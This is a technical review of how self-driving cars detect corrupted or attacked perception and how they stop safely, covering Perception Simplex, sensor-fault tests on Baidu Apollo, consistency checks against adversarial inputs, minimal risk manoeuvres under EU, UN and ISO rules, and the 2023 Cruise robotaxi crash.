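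Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were at a suitable distance and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check accepted 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. They found no missed obstacles, which is a good result, but many of the 7,565 cases show the same object in successive scans, and the researchers judged the 163 doubtful cases themselves.

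They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above it, the car with Perception Simplex collided more often than the car that braked immediately.

### What Perception Simplex cannot judge

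Perception Simplex checks only whether an obstacle exists. It cannot read a stop sign or a traffic light, and it does not detect when the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a vehicle. Once the network reports an obstacle, the safety program releases the brakes, even if the planner then drives into the obstacle. The researchers note that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, but the safety program cannot make that judgment.

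Under this rule, Perception Simplex would probably not have intervened in Tempe. Uber's software had Elaine Herzberg on its list of objects but predicted her movement wrongly. Perception Simplex's guarantee also does not cover a person crossing the road.

Braking for everything the network misses can also make the car hard to use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the lane next to a simulated car and made the driving software ignore it. The car could have driven past safely, but with Perception Simplex it completed only 1 of 10 runs. Synergistic Simplex also uses the lane markings the network detects. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. With it, the car completed 7 of 10 runs and had no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane,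 the car crashed in all 10 runs without protection and in none with either safety program.

The safety program now depends partly on a neural network, which safety engineers normally avoid. The researchers prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds as long as lane detection is correct. But in their test, one network detected both lanes and obstacles. A patch or a corrupted weight that affects the shared features could make both outputs wrong, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Their formulas show that the risk is then higher than with the original Perception Simplex, but no higher than without a safety program.

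In a separate test, the safety program sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so that it could replan before the car had to stop. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

### When sensors disagree

A camera and a lidar rarely fail for the same reason, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is right. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in 0.01% of empty scenes. A third sensor allows a vote, but only on questions that all three can answer. For example, a camera, a lidar and a radar can't vote on the colour of a traffic light,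 because only the camera can detect it.

In most cars, a fusion network combines the sensor data earlier, before there are finished lists to compare. It learns during training how much to rely on each sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems on recorded drives, disturbing either the camera pictures or the radar data.

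Mild motion blur in the camera images cut one detector's score by 20%, and strong blur cut both detectors' scores by 25%. Blur affected the systems that estimate distance more, with mild blur increasing the average error by 251% in the worst case. In contrast, deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the detection scores by less than 3%.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors propose objects from the camera picture and then keep only the radar points that match them. This is why the radar faults had little effect, but it also means that correct radar points can do little to restore an object the camera has missed. The loss straight ahead may also exceed 25%, because the researchers blurred only the front camera and the scores levelled off at nearly the same value under every kind of strong blur.

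Data from different sensors can also match despite a dangerous error. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker alters the lidar data so that a pedestrian appears farther from the car. The paper shows that the false position still matches the camera image and passes a simple overlap check, because a camera records an object's direction much better than its distance. Comparing how the objects in the scene relate to one another, such as which is in front, exposes the change.

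### Fault tests on Baidu Apollo

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether a complete driving system tolerates bad sensor data. They used Baidu's Apollo, which combines cameras and lidar, and simulated 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. For each fault, they created 100 traffic scenarios and searched for the fault settings, such as the angle of a misaligned sensor, that did the most harm. They counted a scenario only if Apollo drove through it safely without the fault.

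| Fault | Scenarios out of 100 with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera knocked out of alignment | 0.6 |
| Camera overexposed | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar with some weak or dead beams | 60.8 |
| Strong light shining into the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar knocked out of alignment | 95 |

The figures are averages over ten repetitions. They cover more than crashes, because a "safety violation" could also mean that the car blocked other traffic, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination in time. The search for harmful settings also makes the figures higher than everyday rates, and random settings produced fewer violations.

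Apollo handled minor camera faults well because the lidar still supplied the positions of objects, but it handled lidar faults badly. A misaligned lidar is especially dangerous because it produces a complete, normal-looking set of points that are all in the wrong place. Apollo relies most on its lidar, while the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested rely most on their cameras. In both studies, the sensor the system relied on most was its weak point.

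Strong light affected both sensors at once and increased the number of violations. This is a natural common-cause failure that a low sun or an oncoming headlight could produce. The lidar also could not correct some camera faults. When a colour fault turned the picture reddish, Apollo classified a green light as red and stopped, and when the fault turned the picture yellowish, it classified a yellow light as green.

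Tian and colleagues then repeated some of the failures with a real Apollo vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar slightly, or shone a powerful torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the selected failures recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the turned lidar and 92% with the torch. Because they selected only cases that had already failed in simulation, these percentages measure how realistic the simulation was, not how often such a car fails.

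### Objects that behave implausibly

Software can catch some wrong outputs without a second sensor by checking for impossible changes, such as a car appearing from nowhere ten metres ahead or a stop sign turning into a speed limit sign as the vehicle approaches. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in each lidar scan with those predicted from earlier motion. The method detected false cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and could process 41 scans a second.

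*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves the way its label predicts. If an adversarial pattern makes the network label a pedestrian as a car, PercepGuard can detect the error because the pedestrian still moves like a person. In tests with real displays and projectors, it detected 96% of the attacks on average.

An attacker can get past such a check by keeping an object's apparent behaviour plausible. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's detected position without changing its class, so that the car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of the study's 400 attack scenes. Checks on movement also need a track to examine, and there is none if a sticker hides a sign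 from the first picture onwards.

Other methods look at more of the scene. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object has the parts its class should have. Attackers who knew about the check needed changes 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on object tracking. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a network to detect mismatches between neighbouring cameras where their views overlap, and between one moment and the next. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) has a language model make the driving decisions, since it can detect contradictions. When an attack made the car's data show the vehicle ahead jumping into the left lane, the model detected the jump and moved the car to the right lane.

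Chen and colleagues compare two networks that do different jobs on the same picture. One draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. The consistency score combines the share of boxes with a matching outline, C₁, and the share of outlines with a matching box, C₂:

C = 2 × C₁ × C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If the first network finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and 6 match, C₁ is 0.6, C₂ is 0.75 and C is 0.67. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on normal pictures and 0.1 or less when an attack targeted one of the two. An attack designed to fool both networks and make their errors agree raised the average to 0.52. Even then, given one attacked picture and one normal one, the check would score the attacked picture lower about 95% of the time. That is not reliable enough for an alarm that stops the car, because a car processes tens of thousands of pictures an hour.

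Surprisingly, networks with similar backbones made the best pairs for this check. The attack made both networks report false objects, but different ones, so they disagreed strongly. Such a pair is good at raising an alarm, but both outputs are wrong, so a car that has to keep driving needs a second source that still works.

A detailed map can help with signs, which most of these checks cover poorly. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera detects none, the car can stop anyway. A map can't confirm a temporary sign at roadworks or the current colour of a traffic light. The check also fails if the car's estimate of its position is wrong, and attackers can shift that estimate by interfering with the lidar. Some production cars store the signs they have detected, which makes it harder to hide a sign after the car has detected it but also keeps any false sign in memory.

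### Asking the network how sure it is

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Researchers distinguish uncertainty in the data, as when a figure is distant and blurred, from uncertainty in the network, which arises when an object is unlike anything in its training data. One way to measure the second kind is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks score the same object 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the wide spread matters more than the average of 0.56 because it suggests that the object is unfamiliar.

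Comparing the outputs of five networks to estimate uncertainty can reveal ordinary errors that no hardware check would find, but it takes about five times the computing. It is also weaker against an attacker, because one altered picture can mislead several similar networks, and all five may then give nearly the same wrong answer. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but provide no guarantees.

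### Training against attacks and proving resistance

The methods so far look for a wrong answer after the network has given it. Adversarial training tries to prevent the wrong answer by including attacked pictures in the training. In general form, it looks for the weights W that solve

minimise E[max L(F_W(x + δ), y)], with δ no larger than ε

For each training picture x with correct answer y, the inner step finds the change δ that most increases the network's error L. The outer step adjusts the weights to keep L small even on the changed picture.

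This protection can make a detector less accurate on normal pictures. Chen and colleagues applied RobustDet, a related method that also adapts the network's filters to each picture, to the Faster R-CNN detector from the first table. Its score under attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but its score on normal pictures fell from 30.2 to 19.8. A car with this detector would detect objects less accurately in everyday driving and would still detect them very poorly under attack. The researchers were comparing RobustDet with their own method, and they think better tuning could improve both scores. Adversarial training also works best against attacks that the designers know about.

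Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. One defense against stickers makes each feature depend on only a small part of the image. Suppose 100 such features vote on what a sign is, and a sticker of a given size can affect at most 20 of them. If 75 would vote for "stop sign" without the sticker, "stop sign" still wins 55 to 45 in the worst case. The proof holds for any pattern on a sticker of that size.

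A proof of robustness covers only input changes within its stated limit. Many proofs and training methods assume that an attacker changes every pixel slightly, for example by 16 of 255 brightness steps. A black sticker on a white surface changes a few pixels by almost the full 255, so such a proof does not apply to it. A proof about stickers is more relevant to driving, but it doesn't cover a larger sticker, a projector, or a laser aimed at the lidar. It also shows only that the network's answer will not change, and that answer may already be wrong. According to Bansal and colleagues, existing methods can verify deep networks only for small sets of inputs, which cover far less than a car might encounter.

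### Which safeguard catches which cause

Checks on the network's output can catch errors caused by hardware faults as well as by adversarial inputs, because they can detect a missing obstacle regardless of the cause. They must run on hardware that the fault has not affected. Separate hardware is practical for Perception Simplex, whose detector needs only 40 milliseconds on a single core of a small vehicle computer. The table assumes that each check has its own working hardware, except in the first four rows, which describe protection inside the main computer.

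| Safeguard | Transient fault | Permanent fault | Adversarial input | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | Most flips in memory | Some memory defects | No | No |
| Same calculation on two processors | Yes | Yes, if only one is damaged | No | No |
| Range check | Large errors | Large errors | Rarely | Rarely |
| DiverseAV | Most dangerous faults | Most dangerous faults | Rarely | Rarely |
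| Perception Simplex | Missed obstacles | Missed obstacles | Missed obstacles, if the lidar data are sound | Missed obstacles |
| Comparison of separate sensors | If one sensor's result is still right | If one sensor's result is still right | If the attack fools only one sensor | If the sensors fail differently |
| Consistency over time | Sudden changes | Sudden changes | Implausible movement or labels | Implausible movement or labels |
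| Two networks with different tasks | If their results differ | If their results differ | Most attacks tested | If their results differ |
| Map | Errors about permanent signs | Errors about permanent signs | Errors about permanent signs | Errors about permanent signs |
| Uncertainty estimate | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often for unfamiliar objects |
| Adversarial training | No | No | Prevents some errors | Rarely |
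| Certified robustness | No | No | Prevents errors within the proven limit | No |

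## How does a vehicle stop safely when it cannot trust its perception?

To stop safely, a vehicle that cannot trust its perception needs another source of information about the road. A backup computer with its own sensors can provide this, or the vehicle can follow a stopping path it calculated before the fault. Without either, it can only brake blindly. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), even a hard stop takes 52 metres, and the vehicle may leave its lane or hit something in that distance. The quality of the fallback therefore limits how fast the vehicle can safely drive.

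### Minimal risk manoeuvres and other ways to stop

A minimal risk condition (MRC) is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that brings the car to that state. These definitions appear in the ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), which takes its definition of the MRC from SAE's vocabulary. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define both terms similarly but also call the stopped state "a safe condition".

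In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) consider that too strong. They describe an MRC as the least risky state available in the situation, which may still be dangerous. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could be in an MRC. Recent UN drafts use a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) lists an amendment that specifies "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

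*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may ask the driver to take over, sets different triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and an emergency manoeuvre. An MRM begins when the driver does not respond to a takeover request, or after a severe failure. An emergency manoeuvre begins when a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it. According to ISO, an MRM should stop the car as safely as achievable, not as quickly as possible, while collision avoidance continues to run independently. But if collision avoidance uses the same corrupted perception as the driving system, it may miss the same obstacle.

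The standard uses a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for when the automated driving system fails so severely that it can no longer control the car and another part of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop along its path. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between a partly and a fully incapacitated driving system but concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. Corrupted perception is hard to classify because the system can still steer and brake but may do so based on wrong information about its surroundings.

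### From the alarm to the call for help

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s when a check raises an alarm, for example because the lidar and the camera disagree. Every tenth of a second before it brakes adds 2.5 metres to its stopping distance.

The car first has to find out what is wrong. The EU rules require the driving system to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still do the whole driving task. If it can, it may continue. For a quick diagnosis, the system might process the same image on separate hardware, which would expose a calculation error but not an adversarial sticker. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), and many of them, such as a lost radio connection or violent passengers, leave perception intact. In those cases the car can plan its stop in the usual way, which it cannot do if the fault is in perception itself.

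Next, the car chooses a manoeuvre that suits the fault and the road. The entry for *minimal risk condition* in Connected Automated Driving's online vocabulary gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the EU rules require the manoeuvre to take account of what still works.

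A backup computer needs control of the brakes and steering to carry out the manoeuvre. Taking control is fairly simple when the main computer has crashed, because its commands stop arriving. After a silent data corruption, the main computer keeps sending commands that look normal, so the brake controller needs a rule for ignoring them. In the Uber car that crashed in Tempe, the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands, which was one reason Volvo's emergency braking was off.

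During the manoeuvre, EU rules require the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. The car must stop in the safest possible place and warn its passengers and other road users, for instance with its hazard lights. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call that person, who can see inside and around the vehicle through cameras.

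A remote operator may recognise a stop sign that stickers have hidden from the network. But a car travelling at 25 m/s will usually stop before anyone understands the situation. The EU rules also forbid the operator from driving the vehicle, so the operator cannot replace the failed perception.

The car should check an alarm before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), because under the ISO standard the driving system can't return to normal operation automatically once the manoeuvre has begun. A temporary stop within normal operation does not count as an MRM, so a car could presumably ease off the accelerator while it checks.

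### In the lane, on the shoulder or farther on

The simplest response is to brake in the current lane. From 25 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 4.2 seconds and 52 metres, while gentler braking at 3 m/s² takes 8.3 seconds and 104 metres. The ISO standard distinguishes a straight stop from an in-lane stop, in which the car also steers to follow its lane.

Stopping on the shoulder takes the car out of traffic but requires more time and information. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) normally may not start in the first three seconds. The car should aim to keep its sideways acceleration below 1 m/s², not counting what a bend causes. Moving 3.5 metres sideways within that limit takes at least 2 × √3.5 = 3.7 seconds. If the car keeps its speed until it reaches the shoulder and then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 15 seconds and 273 metres in total.

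The car can also drive on slowly to a better place to stop, which engineers call limping home. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for restricted operational design domains, in which a damaged vehicle may continue under tighter limits, such as a lower speed.

| Response at 25 m/s | Time | Distance | What the car has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane at 6 m/s² | 4.2 s | 52 m | Lane and obstacles ahead |
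| Brake in lane at 3 m/s² | 8.3 s | 104 m | The same, twice as far ahead |
| Move to the shoulder, then brake at 3 m/s² | 15 s | 273 m | Also traffic behind and whether the shoulder is free |
| Slow to 10 m/s and stop 1 km ahead | 98 s | 1,000 m | Nearly everything it needs in normal driving |

To reach a safer final position, the car usually has to depend on its perception for longer. Limping home is reasonable after losing one of several overlapping sensors or a spare power supply, but it is a poor response to a corrupted network because the car would have to rely on that network for more than a minute and a half.

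### A stop that still needs perception

Gentle braking makes a rear-end collision less likely. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough.

But a gentle stop also doubles the distance over which the car needs to perceive the road. On a bend with a radius R, a car that brakes in a straight line over a distance d moves away from the centre of its lane by roughly

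d² / (2R)

On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, this comes to 1.4 metres over the hard stop and 5.4 metres over the gentle one. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it would be partly outside its lane after the hard stop and entirely outside it after the gentle one. Holding the steering wheel at its last angle helps only while the bend's radius stays the same.

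Steering with the main perception system could be even worse. Suppose a corrupted weight makes the network miss stationary trucks, and one is parked on the shoulder. When choosing a place to stop, the planner would treat the shoulder as empty and steer the car into the truck. Stopping straight in the lane would have avoided that collision.

Before a lane change in a minimal risk manoeuvre, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car that detects no vehicle behind it to assume that one is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. This is a good precaution against limited range, but it doesn't solve the problem of corrupted perception, because a vehicle that the network has missed may be within range and much closer than the assumed one.

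Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), because minimising risk means considering the actual situation and estimating the risk of each possible response. Such a manoeuvre may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other. They add that even a proper MRM can be unsafe.

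Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the first vehicle braked and how quickly the second reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions braking this way could be considered unsafe.

Their argument is about which stops count as MRMs. A blind stop may still be the best response left if all sensors have failed, because driving on is worse. For corrupted perception, their reasoning also suggests a stricter test than the one they state, which is that analysing the surroundings must actually reduce the risk. If a car plans its stop with a network that has missed the parked truck, it has analysed its surroundings but has not reduced the risk from the truck.

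### A backup with its own sensors and power

A backup computer can perceive the road independently while the car stops. Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system whose only task is the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). They note that definitions differ on who performs the manoeuvre. In SAE's definition, a user or the automated driving system brings the car to the minimal risk condition (MRC), while an earlier design by Ackermann uses a separate system.

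A separate system for stopping the vehicle can be much simpler than the main one because it doesn't have to follow a route. To stop in the lane, it needs to find the lane edges and any obstacles over the next 50 to 100 metres. Obstacle detection, at least, can run on a single processor core without a neural network, as the geometric lidar detector in Perception Simplex does. But Perception Simplex only brakes. A backup that steers to the shoulder would also have to check the shoulder and the traffic behind.

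A backup system helps only against failures it does not share with the main system, so it needs its own power supply and sensors. It also needs a different way of detecting obstacles, because a sticker that fools one network will also fool an identical copy.

The same criterion applies to suppliers' hardware. NVIDIA's Hyperion platform, for example, has two computers, but how well they withstand an adversarial input depends on the sensors and software each one uses.

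The brakes may need their own fallback. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes brakes whose default state is closed, so the car stops if the power fails. A corrupted weight does not cut the power, so these brakes would stay open unless another check triggered them.

The same paper points out that a safe stop depends on where the car is when the failure happens. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 14 m/s (50 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16.3 metres to stop. If the backup starts braking 20 metres before the crossing, the car stops in time. If it starts at 10 metres, the car reaches the crossing at about 8.7 m/s, and the backup can only make a collision less severe. The paper recommends that designers use distance and speed to calculate the point beyond which the car cannot stop in time, and document it.

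### Stopping paths computed in advance

A car can also prepare its stop while everything still works. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always has a verified stopping path ready. At each planning step, the planner looks for a new plan that would still leave the car a safe way to stop at the next step. If it finds one, the car follows it and stores the new stopping path. If not, the car follows the stopping path stored at the previous step.

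*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same approach and explains why the car always has a safe path. The car starts with one, and at each later step it either finds another or follows the one it has. To verify a path, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, which is everywhere they could get to in the time available, and checks that the car stays clear of these areas.

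Reachable sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be up to 8.3 metres away by the end of the hard stop from 25 m/s, and 16.7 metres away by the end of the gentle one. If the planner allowed for everything other road users might do, it would often find no safe path. The 2026 planner therefore assumes that they obey certain traffic rules, so a verified path can become unsafe if someone breaks those rules.

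The plan also has to reach far enough ahead. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) gives a minimum duration T for each planned path:

T ≥ τ_plan + D_stop / v_max

Here τ_plan is the time allowed for finding a new plan, D_stop is the stopping distance and v_max is the highest speed. With half a second for planning, a top speed of 11 m/s and a stopping distance of 15.4 metres, T is 1.9 seconds. At top speed, the car covers about 21 metres in that time. The paper assumes that sensor data reach the planner instantly. The 296 milliseconds that the Sony Honda computer takes from camera shutter to plan would add as much as 3.3 metres.

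*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the aim in more general terms. If x(t) is the state of the car at time t, a stopping plan must satisfy

x(t_end) ∈ X_MRC, and x(t) ∈ X_safe for every t up to t_end

The car must reach a minimal risk condition within a finite time and remain in a safe state throughout. Which states count as safe, and which as minimal risk conditions, depends on what has failed. The review treats every minimal risk condition as safe, but Kröger and Brettin dispute this. The review also warns that the stopping manoeuvre itself might cause a collision if other road users do not behave as expected.

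In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024), the car's computer regularly calculates the best emergency stop for the current situation during normal driving and uses the result to set a hydraulic and mechanical system. If the electronics fail, this system carries out the preset manoeuvre "blindly", without depending on any particular electrical component still working.

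It is debatable whether a preset stop counts as an MRM. The computer analysed the surroundings when it planned the stop, which partly meets Brettin and colleagues' condition. But the ISO standard describes an MRM as a manoeuvre during which the vehicle continuously looks for ways to reduce risk. A preset stop cannot do that, so it would not change if a child ran into the road two seconds after the failure.

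### When the stored path is already corrupted

A stored path's safety depends on the perception used to plan it. These planners allow for someone stepping out of an area the sensors can't see, such as the space behind a parked van. But they don't protect a pedestrian in plain view whom the network has failed to detect, because they treat that part of the road as empty.

The age of the data matters too. Suppose the car stores a new stopping path every tenth of a second, and a check raises an alarm half a second after a weight became corrupted. The last five paths may be based on corrupted data, so the car should use an older one. By then, however, it has travelled 12.5 metres past the point where it should have started braking to follow that path.

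Designers can allow for this by verifying that each path is still safe if the car starts it late. With speed v, deceleration a and a detection delay t_d, the clear distance has to be at least

v × t_d + v² / (2a)

At 25 m/s with a half-second delay, the hard stop takes 65 metres and the gentle one takes 117 metres. The reachable sets must also cover the extra half second. The stored path is therefore more useful when the alarm is fast, and it doesn't help if a fault never raises an alarm. The method also works better against a sudden hardware fault than against a sticker on a sign, because the network may have misread the sign from the first image, in which case no earlier path accounts for it.

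### Driving no faster than the fallback can handle

If the backup's reliable range is short, the car can drive more slowly. The Perception Simplex formula for the highest safe speed applies here too, with the backup's reliable range as the distance and the time from the fault to the start of braking as the delay. The table assumes a half-second delay and a stationary obstacle.

| Reliable range of the backup | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² |
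|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 75 m | 71 km/h | 98 km/h |
| 120 m | 91 km/h | 126 km/h |

At 90 km/h, a backup with a range of 75 metres can stop the car in time only by braking hard, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. To allow a gentle stop, designers have to lower the speed to 71 km/h or fit better sensors.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to the whole operational design domain, proposing that a vehicle should drive only where its dedicated system can perform an adequate MRM. They focus on remotely driven vehicles, because nobody can guarantee a reliable radio connection, but the reasoning also applies to a car whose main neural network may fail. For example, even if a car's main sensors could handle fog, it should stay out if the backup can't find a safe stop there.

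Some rules already link speed to the fallback. UN Regulation No. 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars that park themselves to 30 km/h and requires them to go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) when they recognise damage. At that speed, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in less than nine metres, so it has little need for a complicated manoeuvre.

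### Which response does the least harm?

The alarm may be false, and most alarms probably will be if the detector checks for very rare faults. The ISO standard doesn't cover how to detect failures or decide when to start a minimal risk maneuver, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. Manufacturers therefore have to work out both themselves.

One way is to compare the expected harm of each response. If p is the probability that perception really is corrupted, then

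expected harm = p × harm if corrupted + (1 − p) × harm if the alarm is false

The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. They stand for extra serious crashes per 100,000 alarms.

| Response | If perception is corrupted | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stop on the shoulder, using the main perception | 300 | 5 |
| Stop in the lane | 60 | 50 |

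With these figures, the car should keep driving if the chance of corruption is below about 0.7%. Between 0.7% and 16%, stopping on the shoulder does the least harm, because the car's perception is probably sound and can guide it out of traffic. Above 16%, the car should stop in its lane, because the risk of steering with bad data outweighs the risk of being hit from behind.

A quick check on separate hardware can move p from one range to another, but when an obstacle is already close, waiting for the result may do more harm than good.

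An independent backup would affect the choice of manoeuvre more than a better estimate of p would. Suppose the backup could guide the car to the shoulder with 10 serious crashes per 100,000 when the main perception is corrupted, instead of 300. Stopping on the shoulder would then be better than driving on whenever p exceeded about 0.5%. It would also be better than stopping in the lane at every value of p, so the car could choose where to stop without first knowing whether its main perception was wrong.

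The actual harm from stopping in a lane depends on the road. It is much lower on a quiet street than on a motorway with no shoulder, and it continues for as long as the stopped car blocks the lane. A full stop is not always a safe state, as the 2018 work on verified stopping paths also notes, so the planner has to consider where the car will end up as well as the path there.

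## When is stopping the wrong response?

Stopping is the wrong response when it would do more harm than driving on carefully. A stopped car can cause a crash on a motorway or hold up an ambulance in a narrow street, and a hundred cars that stop at once can block main roads across a city. But moving again can be worse, as in San Francisco in 2023, when a robotaxi that had stopped after a collision began to pull over and dragged a pedestrian.

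### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

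| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
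| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The investigators calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. When the car did brake, its software had not identified the obstacle, but detecting one was enough to trigger an emergency stop.

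According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem chose the car's fallback after an impact based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car often pulled over out of traffic, and in other cases it stayed where it was. In this collision, the car pulled over because the subsystem wrongly registered a side impact.

This diagnosis relied on the objects the software had tracked just before the impact, and the car's body largely hid the pedestrian from its lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her legs caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

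The crash shows that a fallback can depend on the same perception that has just failed. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, but a flipped bit or an adversarial pattern that changed the apparent point of impact could lead to the same wrong choice.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The remedy was a software update that changed only how the car responded after a collision. Cruise said the updated car would have stayed where it was, but the update would not have prevented the first impact. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

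Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without approval from the remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, and the video showed the pedestrian on the bonnet, so a short wait would probably have prevented the dragging. He also suggests that the hasty pullover may have been a response to criticism of robotaxi companies for cars that stopped and blocked the street.

### Cars that stop and stay

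*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 incidents from public hearings, city documents and news reports. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The survey also describes a robotaxi that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and held up an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away.

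The list shows what can happen but not how often it happens. One entry is about a food delivery robot, and others are about cars that failed to stop, including one that drove away from police officers. The survey also mentions a pedestrian pinned under a tyre and attributes the additional harm to a sudden stop. If this incident is the Cruise crash, the survey's account conflicts with Cruise's own filing, in which the harm came from the car moving after it had stopped.

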